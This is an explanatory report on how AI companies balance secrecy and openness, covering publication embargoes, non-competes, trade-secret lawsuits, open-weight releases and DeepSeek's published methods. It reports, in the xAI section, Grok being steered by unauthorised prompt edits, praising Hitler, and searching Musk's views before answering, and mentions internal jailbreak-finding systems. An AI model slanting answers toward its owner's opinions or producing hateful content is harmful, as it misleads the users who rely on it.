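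He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seemed unworried, as *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares rose on the news. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but said that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. That estimate doesn't count what the company might gain by setting up protections for the next model's weights before training begins.

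### Does Anthropic choose its own evidence?

Anthropic chooses which of its research to publish, so it controls much of what the public knows about it. Matuschak complained that the 2023 statement never discussed the incentives of Anthropic's founders, funders and employees, who would all face pressure to move faster. They also have reasons to prefer some findings to others. Anthropic could report many real problems with Claude and still omit one serious enough to stop a release.

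Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal the company set in February 2026 to build an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. In October it announced that it had succeeded, almost three months early. The claim may well be true, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result, and it had an interest in the outcome.

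Anthropic replies that it has deliberately given up some of this control. Its Risk Reports must assess the overall danger from its models, acknowledge significant risks and disclose each redaction. Outside reviewers can read a full or nearly full version and publish their disagreements, provided they don't reveal confidential information. These reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must be approved by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the board and helps oversee the company. Anthropic's record partly supports its reply, since it has published accounts of Claude's misbehaviour that don't benefit it commercially. METR has also examined Anthropic's internal models and, according to Mowshowitz, has questioned the methods behind its Risk Reports.

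Anthropic has to arrange an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The company's leaders can decide whether both conditions apply, but the trust can also find that a report is too heavily redacted, or request a review at any time. In February 2026, Anthropic said its models did not yet require outside review, though it was running trials.

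Embedded evaluators could address selective evidence better than reviewers can. A reviewer starts from a report Anthropic wrote, whereas an evaluator with an employee's access might find something the company left out. How much the public would learn depends on what Anthropic allows the evaluators to publish.

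## Why do Google DeepMind and Meta share less than they did?

Google and Meta each built an AI laboratory that ran much like a university department, and their rivals built products on what the researchers published. Both companies later began to share less. Google never released the weights of its flagship Gemini models, and in 2023 it also began to hold back papers. Meta, by contrast, gave away the weights of its main Llama models until 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, warned that the company would have to be careful about what it released next.

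### Google puts products before papers

In 2017, eight Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Google put a transformer model called BERT into its search engine in 2019, while OpenAI built its GPT models, and eventually ChatGPT, on the same design (Márquez, *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*).

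In those years Google published freely about how its models worked but was cautious about releasing them, so outsiders often could not use them. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* describes executives who feared that public demonstrations of AI could hurt the company's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's revenue.

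ChatGPT's success reversed this. In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT launched, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told his research division that it would now share papers only after turning the work into products. The Washington Post reported the decision that May in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*. The division had published nearly 500 studies since 2019, and Dean said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading them. Google meanwhile made it easier to launch experimental AI tools.

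The account of Dean's announcement comes from two anonymous people who knew about the meeting. An employee who attended recalled a feeling that "OpenAI was beating us at our own game." Google's printed reply defended how it reviews products but did not address the publishing rule. The timing makes the account believable, since language model researchers said approval had become harder to get in December 2022, when executives declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. OpenAI published its uninformative GPT-4 report a month after Dean spoke, so Google was not following OpenAI's example.

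Brian Kihoon Lee, a researcher whom Google had laid off that January, explained the logic in a blog post about "peacetime" and "wartime". In peacetime, a company can publish a discovery that helps everyone, because the company grows along with the field. In wartime, it also has to consider what its competitors gain. Publishing the transformer paper would have been a good decision by peacetime reasoning and perhaps a terrible one by wartime reasoning.

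Some employees worried that, while they waited for approval, other researchers would publish first. Others feared that Google would use the new rule to bury awkward findings. They saw a precedent in the case of a 2020 paper on the harms of large language models by the leaders of Google's Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and their colleagues.

### DeepMind's publication review

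In April 2023 Google merged Dean's main research group, Google Brain, with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, ran the combined laboratory. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had made publishing much harder.

The newspaper's sources were unnamed current and former DeepMind research scientists, and other outlets repeated their account without confirming it independently. DeepMind's reply is stronger evidence, because ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says the company acknowledged that its policy had changed.

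The scientists described a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. An author also had to persuade several people that a paper was worth publishing, according to *Shifting Tides*, joshuaberkowitz.us' blog summary of the article. DeepMind blocked some papers altogether. Márquez quotes one researcher who could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today.

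A company that uses its own discoveries six months before anyone else can train a better model on the same chips and still let its scientists publish eventually. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, six months of progress cuts the requirement to about 59% of what it was (2^(−6/8)), though no single paper accounts for all of that progress.

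This reasoning covers papers that explain a method. It does not cover two other kinds of paper that DeepMind reportedly held back:

- **Results that made Gemini look bad.** Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says researchers described the company holding back work that showed its own models performing worse. In one case the comparison was with OpenAI's GPT-4. Such a paper need not teach a rival anything about building models, though it could cost Google customers.
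- **A paper on ChatGPT's weaknesses.** DeepMind reportedly blocked it to avoid looking hostile to OpenAI. A company that cared only about beating OpenAI might have been glad to publish it, unless it expected OpenAI to answer in kind.

DeepMind answered the ChatGPT complaint on safety grounds. It said it followed a policy of responsible disclosure, which gives a company time to fix a security flaw before the public hears of it. That is normal practice and a good reason to delay a paper, but not to block it permanently. The two sides seem to disagree about whether the paper was delayed or permanently blocked, and outsiders cannot settle this without the paper and the correspondence about it.

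DeepMind said that under the wider policy it still published hundreds of papers a year, and that researchers wasted less effort because they learned early in the new process which work they could publish. Both statements can be true of a laboratory that withholds its most valuable results, because the number of papers does not show what they leave out.

One of the scientists also called being unable to publish "a career killer", and some reportedly left because of it. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported figures from the research firm Zeki Data that at first seem to fit this complaint. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to about two to one. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline had coincided with the tighter publication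 rules.

However, 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, more than went anywhere else. Anthropic generally does not publish research that makes models more capable, so scientists who mainly wanted to publish their methods are unlikely to have gone there. The current and former employees who spoke to Nolan gave other reasons for the departures, such as low morale, cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the chance to own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before they went public. The publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive without being the main reason people left.

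### Non-competes and the Ding case

DeepMind uses non-compete clauses to stop researchers from taking its methods to a new employer, which a publication review can't do. The clauses bar departing staff from working for a rival for a set period. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025), drawing partly on Business Insider, reported that they kept some staff out of the industry for months and some senior researchers out for a year, on full "garden leave" pay.

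The evidence for these terms is better than for the embargo. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote under his own name that someone from DeepMind contacted him every week "in despair" about notice periods and non-competes. He was recruiting for a competitor, so he had an interest in the matter. Google said that it used the clauses selectively to protect its legitimate interests and that its contracts were in line with the market.

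Like the embargo, a non-compete keeps Google's knowledge from rivals while it goes out of date. At the same average rate of progress, after a year the field would need only about 35% as much computing for a given result, so much of what a researcher remembered would have lost its value. Google can use non-competes in London because British law permits reasonable ones. California, where Google has its headquarters, does not enforce them, so Google has less protection there. In 2023 California extended its ban to agreements made elsewhere, and some of DeepMind's British researchers were therefore thinking of moving there.

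Google also had a different problem, an employee who copied its files. Linwei Ding joined the company as a software engineer in 2019. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* sets out the evidence from his trial. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by adapting Google's designs. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and left Google within two weeks.

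The files Ding took described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. They did not include model weights. A company with these plans would still have had to manufacture the hardware and train a model, but it could have skipped years of engineering.

The case shrank considerably in court:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
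| March 2024 | Prosecutors indicted Ding, and added charges in February 2025 |
| 29 January 2026 | A jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft |
| 20 August 2026 | The judge threw out the espionage counts and upheld the theft counts |
| 1 September 2026 | The judge sentenced him to a year in prison less one day |
| October 2026 | The State Department imposed sanctions on his business network while he appealed |

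Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In his August ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of that, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a Chinese government talent programme, in which he offered to help China match international computing power. But he applied in late 2023, months after he copied the files. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

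Ding must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each theft count carried a sentence of up to ten years. The US government took further action in October, when it sanctioned five organisations (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

The Ding case is some of the strongest evidence that any frontier developer has lost secrets to an insider, because a jury heard it and a sceptical judge let the theft verdict stand. Google's defences did not prevent about a year of copying, which reflects poorly on them if the thief was "feeble". The case justifies tighter limits on internal access, but it is a much weaker justification for the publication review, because Ding took documents that Google had never intended to publish.

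### What Google still releases

Since February 2024, Google has released open-weight models called Gemma, which it said it had built with the same research and technology as Gemini. They are much smaller than its flagship models, and the largest version of Gemma 3, released in March 2025, has 27 billion parameters. Google's technical report on Gemma 3 describes the architecture, gives the amount of training text, and says that the models were distilled from a larger model, which it does not name. Outsiders can run and modify Gemma, but they can't learn from it how Google built its best systems. OpenAI took a similar approach with gpt-oss a few months later.

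Google released Gemma 3 three weeks before the Financial Times described DeepMind's embargo. Google was evidently willing to give away a finished model while delaying papers about its methods, because a rival gains little from a small model that is already behind the frontier.

Google also continued to publish safety research. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists a March 2025 framework for testing whether AI systems can carry out cyberattacks, and a long paper on building artificial general intelligence safely, published in the month the embargo became public. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and published a report on how it had tested the model for severe risks. Google DeepMind (2025) later agreed to share proprietary models, data and ideas with the institute and to publish joint findings. This agreement gives one outside body a much closer look at the company's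 work than readers of its papers get.

DeepMind therefore divides its research roughly as Anthropic does. Anthropic announced its rule and gave a safety reason for it, but the public learned of DeepMind's rule from unnamed scientists, who gave a commercial reason.

Google's frontier safety framework doesn't explain the publication review either. The framework sets "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm without safeguards, and recommends RAND security levels from 2 to 4 for models that reach some of them. The security levels concern the theft of weights, and a paper comparing Gemini with GPT-4 would not make Gemini's weights easier to steal.

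### Meta and the LLaMA leak

Meta's research laboratory, founded in 2013 under Yann LeCun, had the same academic habits as Google's. On 24 February 2023, the month of Dean's announcement, it published a paper on LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied, and barred commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights.

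Meta had tried a middle way between open and closed by sharing the weights with many approved researchers. That approach depended on all of them keeping the weights private, so a leak by just one ended it. Meta could have closed its next model, but it made the model available to almost anyone.

| Release | Who could have the weights | What Meta disclosed about the training data |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, February 2023 | Approved researchers, until the leak | Each source and its share of the total |
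| Llama 2, July 2023 | Anyone, including most businesses | About 2 trillion tokens of publicly available text; no list of sources |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Anyone, including most businesses; the largest model had 405 billion parameters | About 15 trillion tokens, with rough shares by type of content; no list of sources |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | The same for two models; Meta announced a much larger third, Behemoth, without releasing it | Public and licensed data, and material from Meta's own services; no full list |

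(From Llama 2 onwards, the licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission, which kept the models from its largest competitors.)

With Llama 2, Meta became more open with its weights but less open about its training data. The most obvious reason for the second change is copyright litigation, rather than competition or safety. The LLaMA paper had named a collection of books among its sources, and in July 2023, less than two weeks before Llama 2 came out, several authors sued Meta for copyright infringement. The suit gave Meta good reason not to publish another list. Meta did not give this as its reason, so the connection is inferred from the dates.

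### Zuckerberg's case for openness, and his doubts

Zuckerberg defended open weights in a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which Meta published with Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. Much of it is about business. He resented having to follow Apple's rules when building Meta's services for its phones, and did not want to depend on another company's AI in the same way. Meta also did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving Llama away did not undercut its revenue as releasing a model would have undercut OpenAI's. And he expected competition to be so close that releasing any one model would not give away a large lead.

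He also addressed the objection that open weights help China. He argued that closing American models would not work because adversaries are good at espionage, most technology companies are poorly defended, and a model fits on a thumb drive. Closing them, in his view, would probably leave a few large companies and hostile states with the best models, while universities and small firms went without.

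He was right that the model could fit on a thumb drive. At two bytes per parameter, the 405-billion-parameter Llama takes up about 810 gigabytes, and shops sell one-terabyte drives. RAND also gave him some support that same year when it judged that no company could yet withstand a top-priority operation by a leading state. But theft is likely to spread a model less widely than an open release does. A state that steals a model has to mount an operation, may get only one version, and has reasons to keep it to itself. An open release gives every version to every state, and to criminals who could never have stolen it. A company can also make theft harder by improving its security, for instance by making it impossible to copy weights onto a drive.

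As for criminals, Zuckerberg argued in the letter that large institutions could use open models to hold off small attackers with the same models, because the institutions would have more computing power. That may hold for spam or ordinary hacking, where defenders can respond at scale. It is less reassuring about biological weapons, because one successful attack could do enormous damage and the defender's extra computing power may not help in time.

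Zuckerberg never promised to release everything, and in April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop if a model's abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible. He gave this reservation more prominence on 30 July 2025 in a letter called *Personal Superintelligence*, where he wrote that AI surpassing humans would raise new safety concerns and that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open source".

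As a second reason, he told investors the same day that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to run, so releasing them might mainly help competitors. He added that Meta had never released all its work and expected to go on producing leading open models. In 2020, OpenAI had also cited the difficulty of running large models to justify selling access to GPT-3 through an API.

Meta kept releasing specialised research models after the letter. In November 2025 it published the weights and code of SAM 3, which finds and outlines objects in images and video. In early 2026 it gave METR access to more capable internal language models, which the public could not inspect.

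### Does competition or safety fit the dates?

| Change | Competition at the time | Safety reason offered |
|---|---|---|
| Google delays papers, February 2023 | ChatGPT had launched three months earlier | None reported |
| Meta opens Llama 2, July 2023 | OpenAI led, and Meta did not sell access to models | Outsiders could find and fix flaws in open models |
| DeepMind's embargo, reported April 2025 | Google was racing OpenAI with Gemini | Responsible disclosure, for security flaws only |
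| Zuckerberg's qualification, July 2025 | Llama 4 had disappointed, and Meta was paying heavily for new researchers | New dangers from superintelligence |

Competition fits Google's case far better than safety does. Google restricted papers after a rival released a product, not after a discovery about what its own models could do, as would be expected if safety were the reason. At about the same time, it loosened its standards for launching its own experimental products. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had left to start a competing company, told the Washington Post that even Google's earlier reluctance to launch products came from fear for its revenue rather than caution. The DeepMind embargo covered "strategic" papers, a commercial category, and the one safety argument on record applies to a single kind of paper.

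Google has remained under competitive pressure since. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that Gemini 3 overtook its rivals in late 2025, but that Google had fallen behind again by August 2026, when its strongest released model ranked below models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese companies. Competition could sustain the same secrecy whether a company is ahead or behind, since it would want to protect either its lead or the few advantages it has.

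Meta is harder to judge because competition at first made it more open. While it trailed OpenAI and had no model to sell, giving Llama away weakened rivals that sold theirs and attracted developers who improved it. Those benefits shrank as other companies learned to use Llama for their own purposes. DeepSeek, for example, made some of its small reasoning models by further training Llama models. By mid-2025 Meta was also offering researchers enormous sums to join a new superintelligence laboratory, and it would have made little sense to pay so much for their knowledge and then give the results to the companies they had left.

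Zuckerberg's safety reason concerned models that Meta did not yet have, much like Sutskever's defence of secrecy at OpenAI in 2023. Zuckerberg may still have been sincere, since he had expressed the same reservation more than a year earlier, when Meta was at its most open. But nothing he published in July 2025 identified a new danger in an existing Llama model. Meta's position in the race, however, had changed since the previous summer, and he told investors that helping competitors was one of his concerns.

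## Why does xAI release models and prompts while suing over trade secrets?

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and has often criticised OpenAI for keeping its models closed. xAI has let anyone download two of its older Grok models, and since May 2025 it has published Grok's system prompts. It has also sued a former engineer, OpenAI and the state of California to protect its trade secrets. Meta gave away its main models while they were new, but xAI has released each model only when it had a better one or was about to announce one.

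### The Grok weights

Musk sued OpenAI for departing from its original mission, and OpenAI responded by publishing emails in which, according to Data Phoenix, he seemed to accept that the company would not share all its research. In March 2024, shortly after filing the suit, Musk promised to open-source Grok, and releasing the model made it harder to call him a hypocrite.

xAI kept the promise within about a week. xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) describes a model with 314 billion parameters, which xAI released under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, noted that the model uses a quarter of its weights for any one token, or about 79 billion. Running it still takes about 320 gigabytes of graphics memory, which is at least four of the 80-gigabyte chips then common in data centres.

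xAI released the raw model from the end of pretraining, without the further training that had turned it into the Grok chatbot on X, Musk's social network, so outsiders couldn't study how xAI had tuned Grok. Verdict reported that xAI also left out the training data and Grok's connection to live information.

xAI took longer to release its next model. When it launched Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said it would release Grok 2 once Grok 3 was stable, probably within a few months. In early August he promised the release for the following week. xAI published the weights on 23 August, when it was already selling Grok 4. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* quotes him calling the released model "our best model last year".

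This time xAI released the finished model but not the base model. The European Open Source AI Index's entry for *Grok 2* (which Musk calls Grok 2.5) lists no base weights, training code or information about the data.

The licence was also stricter. It forbids using Grok 2.5 to train other large AI models, except modified versions of Grok 2.5, so competitors may not distil it. The engineer Tim Kellogg complained of "anti-competitive terms". News reports differed on business use. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* called the licence non-commercial, while Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5, But License Restrictions Spark Debate* described limits on commercial derivatives.

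| | Grok-1 | Grok 2.5 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised for | Mid-March 2024 | Mid-2025, then mid-August 2025 | About February 2026 |
| Weights released | 17 March 2024 | 23 August 2025 | Still unreleased in July 2026 |
| Age at release | Five months after pretraining ended | About a year | 17 months old by July 2026 |
| Size | 314 billion parameters | 268 billion parameters | Not disclosed |
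| Licence | Apache 2.0 | xAI's own, with limits on competitors | None yet |
| Left out | Chatbot version, training data, live connections | Raw model, training data, training code | Everything |

When Musk announced the Grok 2.5 release, he promised to release Grok 3 "in about 6 months". On 8 February 2026, near the end of that period, someone asked him on X whether xAI would still release it, and he answered "Yes" (TechBriefly, 2026). The evidence that he missed the date is a summary of a Reddit discussion, *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*. Such a summary is usually a weak source, but thousands of people would have noticed if the weights had appeared.

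xAI is not unusual in withholding its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases from various developers and found that none included the full data recipe. The August 2025 release also had a competitive purpose, or at least a competitive setting. OpenAI had released gpt-oss that month, and Jiang, in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, presented Grok 2.5 as a challenge to China's lead in open models.

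### What the published prompts revealed

Editing the system prompt, a model's standing instructions, is the quickest way to change how the model behaves. Adding a sentence to Grok's prompt can change its answers within minutes, without any training. A single xAI employee with access to the prompt can therefore change what millions of people read.

People seem to have changed Grok's prompt without xAI's approval at least twice in 2025. In February, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. One of xAI's co-founders blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. On 14 May, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation and bypassed its review process, but did not name the person.

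xAI then promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also said it would stop employees from changing prompts without a review and would monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The first measure was new for xAI but not for the industry, since Anthropic had published the main prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024.

GitHub keeps earlier versions of a file, so readers can see what xAI changed and when. But they have to trust xAI that the published prompt is the one Grok receives, and that Grok receives nothing else. Two incidents that July showed why this matters.

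xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI then deleted the line. Readers could see both edits, and the line was a plausible cause. But xAI later said that outdated code had added further instructions to the prompt for 16 hours, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people. If that account is right, the published prompt lacked the most important instructions.

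In the second, users noticed that the newly launched Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on contested subjects. The prompt contained no instruction to do so. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that it was built by xAI and should look up what the company or Musk thought. Training had produced this behavior, so publishing the prompt could not have revealed it. To fix this, xAI edited the prompt again and published the change.

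The published prompts are therefore most useful for catching a crude edit by an employee or an executive. Publishing them also gives away few secrets, because users can often get a chatbot to repeat its instructions.

### The case against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed on 28 August 2025, accuses him of taking its secrets on his way to OpenAI. It gives this account:

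- On 25 July Li received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. The same day, he copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal account, after renaming and compressing them, and deleted his system logs.
- He resigned on 28 July, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. On 1 August he signed a statement that he had returned everything.
- xAI discovered the copying on 11 August, while reviewing its security logs, and demanded the files back. Li changed the password to the account that day and later said he could not remember the new one.
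- In meetings on 14 and 15 August, with his lawyer present, Li admitted taking the files and covering his tracks. He also gave xAI a handwritten statement.

These are xAI's allegations, and Li has denied wrongdoing. The handwritten statement would be strong evidence if xAI has described it accurately, but no trial has tested it.

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted xAI a temporary restraining order on 2 September. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and passwords for inspection and barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed that its files were deleted. Lin found enough evidence for an emergency order, which requires much less than proof of theft.

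The order also allowed Li to object that complying would force him to incriminate himself. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported a criminal investigation of Li and the seizure of some of his electronics. The civil suit was still under way in June 2026.

Even by xAI's own account, its defences did not work very well. The complaint lists background checks, staff training, encrypted devices, recognised security standards and software designed to "detect and prevent" the removal of data. The software did not stop Li, and xAI took 17 days to notice. According to the complaint, Li also had access to components "across the entirety" of xAI's technology. An engineer at a company that compartmentalised access, as OpenAI reportedly did by then, would have had less to take.

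### The case against OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI separately on 24 September 2025, a date given in the Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026). Eight engineers and executives had left xAI in quick succession that summer, nearly all for OpenAI, and xAI alleged that its rival had organised the departures to get hold of its secrets.

The accusations against the eight varied widely. According to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026), xAI said one engineer had uploaded its entire source code to a personal account and another had copied files that included a recording of Musk discussing the company's plans. Two more had kept work chats on their own devices. One tried and failed to open an xAI document about data centres after starting at OpenAI. xAI did not accuse two others of taking anything.

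Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026 because xAI had not alleged that OpenAI encouraged anyone to steal or that the new hires used stolen secrets at OpenAI. "Mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient to constitute misappropriation," she wrote. She gave xAI three weeks to file a better complaint. She refused its request for six months to investigate, saying it should have investigated before suing (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

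The new complaint focused on a presentation Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI claimed that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and wanted to learn what Li knew about it. Lin replied that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work. On 15 June she dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI cannot file the same claims again. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never acquired any of xAI's secrets, according to *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted in Claims Journal.

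Neither ruling cleared the former employees, and Lin wrote that xAI might have valid claims against "a couple" of them. At this stage a judge decides whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a valid claim. Lin's rulings make it hard to use a trade-secret suit to stop a rival from hiring. A company can still sue an employee who takes files, but to sue the new employer it needs evidence of what that employer did.

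### The challenge to California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train their models. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. According to PPC Land, xAI argued that the law is unconstitutional because it takes the company's trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak, and is too vague.

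In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case against it continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The judge was assessing how well xAI had argued its case so far and did not finally decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and in July 2026 the state was urging the appeals court to uphold the refusal, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

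xAI's difficulty was to explain how a summary could give away a secret. A list of the exact sources and the proportions in which xAI mixed them might well help a competitor. A statement that the data included web pages and public posts on X would not. xAI needed to show that the law demanded something closer to the first, and general remarks about the industry could not do that.

### Exposed keys, uploaded files and the merger

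xAI has also let outsiders in by accident. In May 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had posted an API key on GitHub. For about two months, anyone who found the key could query unreleased models, including some that xAI had apparently customised for SpaceX and Tesla, two of Musk's other companies. A security firm had warned the employee in early March, but the key still worked at the end of April. In July Krebs reported that a member of Musk's government cost-cutting team had posted another key, which gave access to more than 50 of xAI's models. Neither key let anyone download weights, but a competitor could have used either to collect answers for distillation.

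In July 2026, users of Grok Build, xAI's programming tool, discovered that it could upload the entire folder they were working in to xAI's storage, putting their own secrets at risk. Willison's *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (2026) quotes one person who ran it in their home folder and saw it upload their password database, documents and photos. Musk promised to delete all the data, and xAI disabled the feature. Within about a day, xAI had published the tool's code under an Apache licence. This let programmers check what the tool sent, but not whether xAI had deleted the data it had received.

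By then xAI belonged to SpaceX, which had bought it in February 2026. The merger changed the name on xAI's products, as shown in SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), which reported the launch of a new flagship that August. The lawsuits continued after the merger. The merger does not explain the delay to Grok 3, because Musk repeated that promise a few days after the deal.

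### Is this a consistent policy?

Giving away old models is compatible with suing over new methods. Federal law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. When xAI published Grok 2.5, it gave up secrecy for that model's weights but not for Grok 4's. Google and OpenAI limit what rivals gain from their open models by making them small, while xAI does so by delaying release, which gives researchers a full-sized but outdated flagship.

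The same distinction applies to most of the software xAI has published, including the code it released in January 2026 for recommending posts on X. That code was current, but it does not explain how to train Grok.

xAI's own complaint against Li is harder to fit in. It says that trade secrets protect "nearly all" of the company's developments, and names model weights and system prompts among them. xAI filed it five days after releasing the Grok 2.5 weights and three months after it began publishing prompts. Its lawyers presumably meant the weights and prompts it had not released, but they did not write that.

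A model's age does not explain why xAI keeps its training data secret. xAI could have described the data behind Grok-1 long ago, when the model stopped mattering commercially, but it released both models without that information and went to court to avoid publishing even a summary. Fear of copyright claims could explain this better than fear of competitors, as it could for Meta, though xAI has not given that reason.

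The timing of the releases depends on Musk, who has announced them in non-binding posts on X. In July 2026 xAI had still not given away Grok 3, although it was five months older than Grok 2.5 had been when xAI gave that model away.

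## What do Chinese developers publish, and what does the state now control?

xAI gives away a model after it has built a better one. DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers give away models they are still selling, and DeepSeek has also published most of the kinds of technical detail that OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report. They disclose far less about their training data. On 16 October 2026, the Chinese government proposed export controls on the country's most powerful models, and immediately began requiring companies to register before transferring the listed technologies abroad.

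### What DeepSeek disclosed about V3 and R1

Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in 2023. The company released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1, a month later. Only DeepSeek can confirm the figures it gives for computing power and data.

| | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Public, along with six smaller models |
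| Licence | DeepSeek's own, which allows commercial use but bans some purposes, such as military ones; the March 2025 update has an MIT licence | MIT, a standard licence with almost no conditions; DeepSeek expressly allows distillation |
| Architecture | 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion work on any one token | The same as V3 |
| Computing | 2.79 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips | Missing from the first paper; about 147,000 chip-hours, according to the version in *Nature* |
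| Training data | 14.8 trillion tokens, with no list of sources | Types and numbers of examples, but not the examples themselves |
| Full training code | Not released | Not released |

DeepSeek explained its methods in enough detail for rivals to copy them. Like gpt-oss, V3 is divided into experts, and in most layers a router picks eight of 256 for each token. If the router picks the same few too often, the chips holding them become overloaded while others sit idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but the penalty can make the model's predictions worse. DeepSeek mostly replaced it with an adjustable number, b, for each expert. The router picks the eight experts with the highest s + b, where s measures how well an expert suits the token, but only s determines how much each chosen expert contributes. After every training step, the program lowers b for overloaded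 experts and raises it for underused ones.

The R1 paper describes how to train a model to reason, which OpenAI had kept private when it released o1. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without worked examples to imitate. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and a program rewarded each answer, mainly for being correct. The program then calculated A = (r − m)/s for each answer, where r is the answer's reward, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training made answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

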